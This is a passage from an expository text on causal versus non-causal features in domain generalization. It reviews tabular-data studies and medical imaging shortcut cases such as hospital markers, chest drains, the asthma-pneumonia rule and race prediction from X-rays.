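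Researchers could look for a pattern's source by experiment. If the pattern comes from the camera, it should change when someone photographs the same dogs with another camera, and if it comes from compression, it should change with the file format. If it survives all such changes, it is more likely to have something to do with dogs. Until someone tests a pattern this way, its good record on test images shows only that it works on images collected in the same way. The engineers who built detectors around the shadow under a car were in a better position because they knew what makes the shadow and could work out when it would be missing.

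## Whether predictors restricted to causes work better in new settings

A team unsure how far to trust a cue might, as a precaution, use only causes of the target. The minimax theorem supports this policy if features can change without limit. Nastl and Hardt tested the policy on more ordinary changes, such as a move from one part of the United States to another, and found that it generally made predictions worse.

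The study used 16 tasks concerning health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is a table in which a row usually describes one person and each column records a feature, such as age or occupation. The model predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question. In one task, it predicts whether employed adults earn at least $56,000 a year, and is then tested on people in New England, who were left out of the training data. In another, it predicts unemployment and is tested on people without a high school diploma, who were also left out.

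Tables suit this test better than photographs because we can look up research on what a variable such as education causes, while it is hard to say what a single pixel causes.

### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it would be hard to argue that the target affects it. Their "arguably causal" group adds features that plausibly affect the target and features where the influence may run both ways. They called a feature anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it would be hard to argue that it affects the target.

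In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups and there are 25 features.

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | Body mass index, diet, exercise, drinking, current smoking, income and others |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, heart disease, past stroke, health insurance |
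| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Obesity is a well-known risk factor for diabetes, but it is missing from the strict group because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Marital status is included because research links marital stress to the disease. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy it.

These classifications are human priors, and some are debatable, although there is evidence behind them. The researchers classified marital status as a cause of diabetes and of receiving food stamps, as an arguable cause of unemployment, and as neither a cause nor an effect of income. To see whether such choices mattered, they removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. A subset clearly outperformed the full set in only one task.

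### Accuracy in the new domain

The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models across 16 tasks. In every task, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, or tied for it within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features beat or tied with those using only the strictly causal ones in every task.

In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the new domain with all the features than with only the causal ones. On this measure, which defenders of causal predictors might consider the one that matters, the strictly causal features did better only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the models had learned to give every patient the same answer. The models restricted to causes did little more than give the same answer in every case in seven of the 16 tasks.

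In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on some of the same tasks, and their results show how much there was to gain. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the training domain and the second is for the new one.

| Task | Same answer for everyone | Neural network with all features |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 67.9%, then 60.2% | 82.9%, then 81.5% |
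| Food stamps | 80.9%, then 78.0% | 84.7%, then 82.0% |
| Diabetes | 87.3%, then 82.6% | 87.7%, then 83.2% |

The figures for "same answer for everyone" are inferred from the scores of invariant risk minimization. On income and food stamps, it scored the same in every run, which suggests that it gave everyone the same answer. On diabetes, it averaged 42.5% and varied greatly from run to run, as one would expect if two runs in five predicted "no diabetes" for everyone and the other three predicted "diabetes".

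So on diabetes, 25 features improve on a blanket "no" by about half a percentage point, and no choice among them could make much difference to accuracy. Income is a much better test. (The overall finding also held when Nastl and Hardt used balanced accuracy, which gives the two answers equal weight.)

Reddy and colleagues also compared the three sets of features across eight tasks. The averages below are for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

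| Features | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from counting more features as causes. Adding the remaining features gains only 0.3 points in the new domain, and with a neural network it loses half a point (from 73.8% to 73.3%). These models had randomly chosen settings, so their results are less reliable than those from Nastl and Hardt's carefully selected models. Still, the evidence is strong against using only features that are certain to be causes, and much weaker against leaving out features that clearly aren't.

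Five tasks had anti-causal features. Alone, these features did no better than giving everyone the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. One possible reason is that an effect can be ambiguous without its context. Someone who didn't work last week might be unemployed, retired or at home with a baby, and knowing their age helps to tell which.

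Some subsets beat the full set in the ASSISTments task, which is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Accuracy at new schools rose when the researchers removed the skill being tested, such as rounding, from the inputs. That skill is about as clear a cause of the outcome as any feature in the study. The researchers don't know why removing it helped, but they observe that the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. Perhaps the training data had too few examples of some skills for the models to learn how hard they were.

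### Were the causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these results don't count against causal theory because the datasets don't meet its conditions. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks where causal features had fallen furthest behind. For each feature, they examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift, meaning how much the feature's link to the target changes between domains.

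Several features labeled "causal" had very unstable links to the target. These included race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulty with seeing in the health coverage task. Many features not labeled causal had links that hardly changed, which gave models that could use them an obvious advantage. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or hidden factors affected both the features and the target.

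A third possibility arises because the theory guarantees stability only for all of a target's direct causes taken together, not for each one separately. Suppose income depends on age and education in the same way everywhere, but young people in one region are unusually well educated. The link between age and income will then differ in that region, even though both features are causes and no variable is hidden.

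Invariant causal prediction is a better check because it tests features in combination. Nastl and Hardt were able to run it on six tasks. In four of them, including income, it found no subset of features whose link to the target was the same across the training domains. In the voting task, it identified no causes. For unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked last week, which is surely an effect of being unemployed. The samples were large enough that trivial differences could make a subset fail the test, so these results don't prove that the relationships changed much. But they suggest that the assumption behind the minimax theorem was false for most of these tables.

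Machlanski and colleagues then built an artificial dataset in which the causal feature wins. They generated the target as

*y* = *a* *x* + *s* (**b** · **r**) + noise,

where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a set of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, *s* is 1. If *s* is still 1 in the test, a model that uses everything does better. If *s* is −1, so that the links to **r** have changed sign, the model that uses only *x* does better.

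It is easy to work out where the advantage changes hands. Let *V* be the variance of **b** · **r**, and suppose that *x* and **r** are unrelated and average zero. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors in the test are

using only *x*: 1 + *s*²*V*

using everything: 1 + (1 − *s*)²*V*.

The model that uses every feature is better whenever *s* is above one half, so the links to **r** have to lose more than half their strength before ignoring them gives lower error. At *s* = −1, the unstable features add four times as much error to the model that uses them as to the one that doesn't.

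However, the experiment supports a preference for stable features, whether or not they are causes. If the formula describes how the data arose, changing **r** would change *y*, so **r** is a cause of *y* by the interventionist definition. It differs from *x* in that its effect is not stable.

### What survives of the original finding

When people who have read the relevant research pick out the causal features in an ordinary tabular dataset, a model that uses only those features will probably be less accurate in a typical new domain than a model that uses every available feature.

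Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether features were stable before including them. But Nastl and Hardt accept the theory, and the objection would be fair if they had been trying to refute it. A developer without data from the new domain can't check stability there either, and would have to rely on much the same expert judgement as Nastl and Hardt did.

Their broader advice has not held up as well. The first version of the study, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), said that practitioners who want to generalize might as well train on all available features. The published version, whose title is a question, limits this advice to "these datasets".

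Causal relationships can also fail to hold in new settings for reasons unrelated to sorting. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but improved it much less in California. Class size presumably affects how much children learn in both states, but the size of the effect depends on circumstances such as who is available to teach the extra classes.

Their explanation of why using every feature works is less convincing. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the rest. That is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when one region has more old people than another, but it fails if they depend on the target, as on the quiet road, where obstacles were rarer and this changed the best guess on seeing a dark band.

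### Hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation. Suppose a state's economic policies affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps, but the data don't include those policies. A model trained in one state learns a relationship between income and food stamps that depends partly on that state's policies. In a state with different policies, the relationship will be different, even if income affects eligibility in the same way.

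One of their simulations shows how misleading this can be. A hidden factor *U* affects a feature *X* and the target *Y*:

*X* = 0.3*U* + noise

*Y* = *X* − 2*U* + noise.

Raising *X* by one raises *Y* by one. But *U* averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other, so *X* averages −0.6 in the first and 0.6 in the second, while *Y* averages 3.4 and −3.4. A line through those two points slopes steeply downwards. In a similar example, Reddy and colleagues found that a model trained on the pooled data learned that *Y* falls as *X* rises, although *Y* rose with *X* within every environment, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Using only the cause, *X*, doesn't prevent this error, because the error is in the learned relationship between *X* and *Y*.

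A variable that has no effect on *Y* can help if it carries information about *U*. Reddy and colleagues call a variable an informative covariate if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither a cause of the target, direct or indirect, nor an effect of it.
- It still helps to predict the target once one knows the environment and all the features that are causes or effects.

In the simulation, each such variable equals 0.1*U* plus noise. An estimate of *U* from one of them has an error ten times as large as the noise. With twenty, the error falls to about 2.2 times the noise, because independent errors tend to cancel. The model's squared error fell as the researchers added more of these variables, up to twenty.

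Something similar may happen in real tabular data. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time from the income task, accuracy in New England dropped noticeably without either marital status or employer-provided insurance. They suggest that such insurance reflects a person's economic and social circumstances, many of which the survey doesn't record.

Reddy and colleagues also state a theorem, which is less secure. Write *I*(*X*; *Y*) for the mutual information between the features and the target, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let *Ŷ* be the model's prediction and *E* the environment. If a hidden factor affects both features and target, and the features are either all causes of the target or all effects of it, the theorem says that

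*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) = *I*(*X*; *Y* | *E*) − *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Ŷ*).

The information in the predictions equals the information the features contain about the target within each environment, minus whatever the model fails to use. The researchers conclude that a model should learn a separate relationship for each environment.

But since the model computes its predictions from the features, it is always true that

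*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Ŷ*).

The theorem can therefore hold only if the features are exactly as informative within environments as they are in the pooled data, and often they aren't. Suppose a booming economy raises both rents and wages in one state but not in another, and rents have only a tiny effect on wages. Rents will predict wages well in the pooled data but hardly at all within either state. The proof fails because it combines two inequalities that can both be true only when the quantities they compare are equal.

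Their evidence that hidden factors shift in real datasets is weak too. They estimated how much the relationship between features and target differs between environments in eight datasets. This difference can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target, but their estimates for seven of the datasets are between 1.88 and 2.13. Different eligibility rules across states would also produce such differences without any hidden common cause. They got their list of likely hidden factors by asking the language model GPT-4o.

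The basic idea doesn't depend on the theorem, and it probably explains part of what Nastl and Hardt found. It can't explain much of the gain in the averages for XGBoost, where the features outside the arguably causal group added only 0.3 points. *When Shifts Happen*, a later set of slides on this work by the same researchers, describes non-causal variables as a help in "approximating invariance". A stand-in for a hidden factor gives that help only while its link to the factor holds. If marital status reflects prosperity in one region and religious custom in another, adding it could make predictions worse.

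### Which comparisons could favour causes

Some datasets cannot show an advantage for causal predictors, even if one exists elsewhere. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) gives a condition under which a benchmark can show one. The non-causal correlations have to reverse in the new domain, or become weak enough relative to the noise. The artificial dataset with *s* = −1 is an example of a reversal.

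On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the new one, which researchers call "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues show that benchmarks with a reversal don't have this strong correlation. One can therefore look for evidence of a reversal by training a few dozen models and plotting their accuracies in the two domains against each other, without knowing which features are causes.

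In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the features that gave the best accuracy in the training domain also gave the best accuracy in the new one, apart from ties and the school exercise. We would expect this if few of the useful non-causal correlations had reversed. Restricting predictors to causes was therefore very unlikely to improve accuracy in the 16 tasks.

This criticism has a limit. If researchers use only benchmarks in which non-causal correlations collapse, causal predictors will do well only because of that choice, and the results won't show how often such collapses happen. Nastl and Hardt drew most of their tasks from an existing collection that other researchers had built to study changes between domains, so the tasks are at least some evidence of which changes people think are worth studying.

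### A few labels from the new domain

Developers often have some labelled examples from the place where they will use a system, and they needn't decide in advance whether to restrict it to causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied this situation for linear models.

Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new patients have a different range of skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears. Nobody knows whether it also affects the second symptom. Causal knowledge therefore narrows the choice to two models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. If that symptom hasn't changed, the model that includes it is better, because using only the causes would waste information.

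One can train both candidates on the plentiful old data and use the few new labels to choose between them. Whether this works depends on the margin Δ, which is the difference between their errors on the new patients. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with enough old data and some limits on how much the features shift, the number of new labels needed is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidates) / Δ,

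and that no method can reliably manage with substantially fewer. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels may take a number proportional to 1/Δ². If the margin is 0.01, and one ignores constants, that is the difference between a hundred patients and ten thousand.

In the models analysed, large changes between domains produce large margins between the candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large change, when a few labels are enough to identify the candidate that has failed. The candidates may be too close to tell apart after a small change, but choosing the wrong one then makes little difference.

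### The cost of extra columns

There is another reason to leave features out, which applies even when nothing changes between training and use. A model has to estimate how much weight to give each feature, and each estimate adds some error. For ordinary linear regression with *p* features, *n* examples and noise of variance σ², the average extra error is

σ²*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1).

With 1,000 examples, fitting 200 features adds 25% to the unavoidable error, while fitting 20 adds 2%. If the other 180 are redundant, dropping them reduces the error without losing any predictive information.

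The features to keep are those in the Markov boundary, which includes effects of the target as well as causes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on 3,450 artificial tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples. Restricting the models to the true boundary reduced the typical error by 35% for ridge regression, a standard linear method, and by 24% for a neural network. The reduction was 12% for TabPFN, a large model trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, and only 4% for XGBoost, which already tends to ignore useless features.

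In practice, the true boundary has to be estimated. Wan and colleagues tried three standard methods, and none could handle more than 200 features, even though knowing the true boundary helps most above that number. On smaller tables, using the estimated boundary rarely gave better predictions than using all the features. With 200 features, the most reliable method improved TabPFN's predictions in only 37% of tasks.

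The main problem is that leaving out a feature that belongs in the boundary does more harm than keeping a redundant one. The omission removes information that more data cannot restore, whereas a redundant feature adds a little error that shrinks as the data grow. Methods for discovering causes tend to select features conservatively, so they often leave out features that belong. Nastl and Hardt's strict definition of a cause has the same bias. When it was used to predict deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features were kept.

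The income task also had nearly a million training examples. With that many, even several hundred columns would add less than a tenth of a percent to the error of a linear model, so there was almost nothing to gain from dropping any.

### "Use only causes"

"Use only causes" is a poor general rule for choosing features. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, it excluded features that would have kept working, and in the school exercise, it kept a feature that did harm. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the cause itself led the model to wrong predictions because a hidden factor had shifted. The skin cancer example suggests that causal knowledge is better used to work out which relationships a given change could disturb.

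These results leave open whether the rule holds for rare or extreme changes. Even if the 16 tasks were a random sample of all the changes that systems encounter, finding no task in which predictors restricted to causes did better would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with their doing better in up to 17% of cases. The tasks are also not a random sample. Several come from the same American census survey, most compare groups of people under broadly similar laws and institutions, and none involves somebody deliberately faking a feature. A change that happens once in a thousand deployments would almost certainly be missing from a collection of this size.

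Whether to guard against such a change depends on how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In an ordinary new domain, XGBoost was about 7 percentage points more accurate with all the features than with only the strict causes. If it were 40 points less accurate in an extreme one (an invented figure), using all the features would still be more accurate on average as long as extreme changes made up less than 7/47 of cases, or about 15%.

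That calculation weights all errors equally. If the errors made after an extreme change were ten times as harmful as the others, the threshold would fall to less than 2%. Income surveys might still fall comfortably below that threshold, but a car whose sensors someone has tampered with might not.

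## Medical systems: one cue, different decisions

The harm an error does depends on what people use the prediction for. Medicine has some of the best-documented examples, because one X-ray can serve several purposes, and a cue that helps with one may be useless or dangerous for another.

### The hospital's marker

Bell and Wang's example of the pneumonia detector and the metal marker comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but on only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

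The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure can be higher because, in nearly three quarters of the pairs it is based on, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the patient without it was at NIH. A system that can tell the hospitals apart can rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

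In the causal graph, the hospital is a shared cause of the image and the label, just as air pressure is a shared cause of the barometer reading and the storm. The hospital affects how the image looks, including the metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. It also affects the label, because hospitals differ in which patients they X-ray and how those X-rays are labelled. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, many of them too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled these X-rays also counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

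The study doesn't show that the pneumonia detector used the token. The well-known heatmaps of the token came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. Nobody removed the token from an image to see whether the pneumonia score changed. The detector may not have needed it, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

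Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the detector used the hospital in some way. They assembled several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals combined and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the figures were 0.899 and 0.641. The gain on the two hospitals combined is clear, but the loss in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

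A health agency predicting where pneumonia cases will turn up should use the hospital as a cue, but that cue doesn't help a radiologist at Mount Sinai decide which X-ray to read first, because all the patients are at Mount Sinai. Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem, because location within the hospital can also be a cue. A network could always identify whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

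### The chest drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain.

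The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

The drain is an anti-causal feature, but the pneumothorax leads to it through a doctor's diagnosis. By the time the drain appears, the doctor has already made the diagnosis that the system is supposed to make.

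The link between drains and pneumothorax may be quite stable, because doctors in many hospitals treat a pneumothorax with a drain. Zech and colleagues warned that models that exploit medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". So testing at a new hospital might not expose a model's reliance on the drain, even though it can expose reliance on the hospital's marker.

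The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove reliance either, because doctors may insert drains mainly for larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see anyway. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has stronger evidence. Earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently on men and women, and drains are not equally common in the two. When *Slicing Through Bias* balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer significant. Developers can also reduce the reliance. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, an algorithm trained on images with the edge of the collapsed lung marked was much less biased towards drains than established algorithms, and had a higher AUC (0.877 against at most 0.778).

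### What an observation is worth to a decision

Decision theory has a test for whether an observation matters. Let *a* be an action, *U* the utility of what follows, and *x* what one might observe before acting. The value of observing *X* is

Σ *P*(*x*) × maxₐ *E*[*U* | *x*, do(*a*)] − maxₐ *E*[*U* | do(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible values of *X*. The first term is the expected utility of someone who looks and then chooses the best action. The second is the expected utility of someone who has to choose without looking. If the same action is best whatever *X* turns out to be, the terms are equal and the observation is worth nothing. So an observation matters to a decision only if it can change which action has the highest expected utility.

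Here are some invented numbers for the drain. A hospital has an archive of 1,000 chest X-rays.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 |
| No pneumothorax | 18 | 882 |

Suppose the billing office wants to know which of these patients to charge for a pneumothorax, and it loses 1 point for each missed or wrong charge. Without any information about individual patients, its best policy is to charge nobody, which loses 100 points. If the office can see the drains, it should charge the 98 patients who have one. It then makes 18 wrong charges and misses 20, losing 38 points. Seeing the drains therefore saves the office 62 points, and it doesn't matter for billing that they were placed after the diagnosis.

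Now suppose that 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department, 100 of them with an untreated pneumothorax. A radiologist can read each X-ray immediately, for a penalty of 1 point, or leave it in the queue, for a penalty of 20 points if the patient has a pneumothorax. Reading it immediately is better whenever the chance of a pneumothorax is above 5%. Here it is 10%, so the radiologist should read every X-ray immediately, for a total penalty of 1,000 points. None of the patients has a drain yet, so checking for one can't change the decision and has no value.

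A system that learned from the archive to rely on the drain would treat its absence as evidence against a pneumothorax, which is worse than ignoring the drain. In the archive, only 20 of the 902 patients without a drain (2.2%) had a pneumothorax. If the system had no other cue, it would give every new patient a 2.2% chance of having one and leave all the X-rays in the queue, losing 2,000 points. MonoDepth made the same mistake when it treated a missing shadow as a sign that the road was clear.

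One could call this a failure of stability, because the link between drain and disease doesn't hold before treatment. But a developer who thinks of the conditions of use as a list of hospitals could easily overlook it. To apply the value-of-information test, the developer has to ask whom the decision is about and what has already happened to them. The causal graph helps by showing that the drain comes after the diagnosis, but the graph is the same for the billing office and the emergency department.

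The test requires someone to set the penalties. If the penalty for a delay were 5 points instead of 20, the radiologist should leave every X-ray in the queue. The value of a cue also depends on what else is known. If the archive included the radiologists' reports, the billing office might not need the drains as a cue.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project to reduce the cost of health care trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died.

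The neural networks were the most accurate models, but one of the others produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that doctors at a project meeting said the reason was "probably" that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. This explanation is plausible, but it was the doctors' interpretation and not the result of an experiment.

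If they were right, two causal paths run from asthma to death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to intensive care, which makes death less likely. In these data, the second effect was larger. Asthma is therefore a cause of death or survival, and a rule to use only causes would have kept it as an input.

The model's forecast was correct for patients who received the usual care, so a hospital could have used it to predict how many of its patients would die the next month. But the project wanted to use the forecast to decide who received that care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die under the usual care, as recorded in the data, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. The decision depends on the 20%, which the data don't contain. This is why the formula for the value of information uses do(*a*).

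Asthma matters a great deal to this decision by the value-of-information test, because it could change the best action from sending a patient home to admitting them. The model had learned the wrong direction for its effect on risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting asthma from the model or editing the model by hand so that asthma raises the risk. If asthma were deleted, the model would treat asthmatic patients like everyone else, which would still underestimate their risk if the doctors were right. Deletion also might not remove the pattern, since the dataset records wheezing and chronic lung disease.

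Testing on held-back patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. An experiment could have, but doctors can't send asthmatic patients home at random. The project's researchers rejected the neural networks mainly because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. There were probably other patterns like the asthma one. In their own, readable model, Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspect for the same reason.

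### Race in an X-ray

Counting the patients who come to harm could, in principle, show that the drain and the asthma rule mislead. People also object to some cues that predict well. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on chest X-rays from other institutions. Radiologists generally believe that they can't identify a patient's race from such images.

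Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. One ninth of an image was usually enough. But the result may not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted race much less accurately from heart ultrasound. They apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and they did not generalize well across institutions.

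Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* that small classifiers could also predict race from the internal representations of six chest X-ray models. As with the depth networks, this doesn't show that the models use race.

If a system does use race, there are two possible complaints. One is that it makes more mistakes about some groups. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray systems wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. This complaint, like the one about the drain, concerns error rates.

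The other complaint applies even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose that patients of one race have a certain lung disease twice as often as other patients because more of them live beside busy roads, and that this holds wherever the system is used. Race would then be a stable predictor, and it could change which patients are worth scanning. One hospital might use it to offer these patients earlier scans. Another might ration scans by the years of life likely to be saved, and give these patients fewer because their life expectancy is shorter. Many people would accept the first policy and condemn the second, although both rest on accurate statistics.

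Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and in the example it affects health through where people live. Race is therefore causally relevant to the disease, but that doesn't settle whether a hospital may act on it. Bell and Wang class this kind of objection under harmfulness. One could add a penalty for unequal treatment to the utility function so that the value-of-information test accounts for it, but choosing the size of the penalty would be a moral judgement.

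A ban would also be difficult to enforce by removing race from the images, since nobody has managed to isolate it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking how well systems perform for each racial group, which requires datasets that record race. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a performance gap between groups may arise because the groups have different diseases, so it tests every group on the same mix of findings and labels.

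### Audits from 2025 and 2026

A case report can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it comes about, but not how common it is, because detectors that work as intended don't get case reports. A failure also goes unreported if nobody notices the cue. A radiologist can recognise a chest drain and a doctor can question a rule about asthma, but some models may rely on patterns that people can't see. The three cases don't show that any patient was harmed, since they concern research models and a project that rejected its neural networks before using them on patients.

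Auditing several models at once gives a better idea of how widespread the problem is. Of the six chest X-ray models that Sourget and colleagues tested, five detected pneumothorax better in X-rays with drains than in those without. The sixth detected pneumothorax no better than chance.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained small classifiers on its internal activity and found an AUC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the group with drains included 10,494 X-rays without a pneumothorax as well as 1,692 with one, so a detector that responded only to drains would have scored 0.5 in both groups. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers looked at five of the images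 and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

Editing the images is a more direct test. *RoentMod* (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays. In every model it tested, this changed the predictions for other diseases as well. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia. Some of these changes may be sound inference, because certain diseases occur together. The generator may also have altered more than it was supposed to.

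*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a more controlled version. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly the X-ray view predicted the answer in the training data. They then edited images to change the view. As the training correlation grew stronger, the AUC on the edited images fell towards chance, while the AUC on the originals declined more slowly. Testing only on the originals would therefore have hidden much of the problem. Adding edited images to the training data reduced the classifiers' reliance on the view. Because the researchers introduced the correlation themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often real datasets contain one like it.

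The hospital marker has a counterpart in pathology, where models analyse images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models that other developers build on, and found that all strongly represent which medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the representations of all but one of the models were enough to identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy. The centre also affected predictions. When the models misclassified tissue, they tended to confuse it with other tissue from the same centre.

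Further training can weaken this tendency. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten such models to ignore differences in scanners and staining. In one model, images of lymph nodes had clustered by medical centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. After retraining, they clustered by cancer and hardly at all by centre, though none of the five centres had supplied images for the retraining. The researchers work for a company that developed the method, but they have released two of the retrained models, so others can check the result.

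These audits mostly concern research models, and there is less evidence about commercial products. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) evaluated one product in two countries and found that it was particularly good at detecting pneumothorax and that its performance varied between centres. The study did not test whether the product relied on drains.

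## Human judgement of relevance, and training on it

The radiologist and the doctors who caught the mistakes about chest drains and asthma knew something the datasets didn't contain. Developers can also ask people in advance which features matter and build the answers into training, but this only makes sense if people judge relevance well. Psychologists have tested whether people do in experiments where the psychologists set the right answer themselves.

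### Choosing the level of description

Many people believe that ants move to higher ground before a storm, but nobody thinks that the ants cause it. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, ask how people know this, given that nobody has checked whether a storm follows when ants climb in fair weather. They answer that people apply what they have learned about broader categories, for example that small, light things don't move large masses of air.

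This works only if the categories are neither too broad nor too narrow. Lien and Cheng propose that people choose the category with the largest contrast, which is

*P*(effect | cause present) − *P*(effect | cause absent).

As a cause of lung cancer, "inhaling fumes" is too broad, because it includes harmless fumes such as steam, which lowers the first term. "Smoking Virginia Slims" is too narrow, because smokers of other brands also get cancer, which raises the second term. The idea is close to proportionality, but it is a claim about how people actually think.

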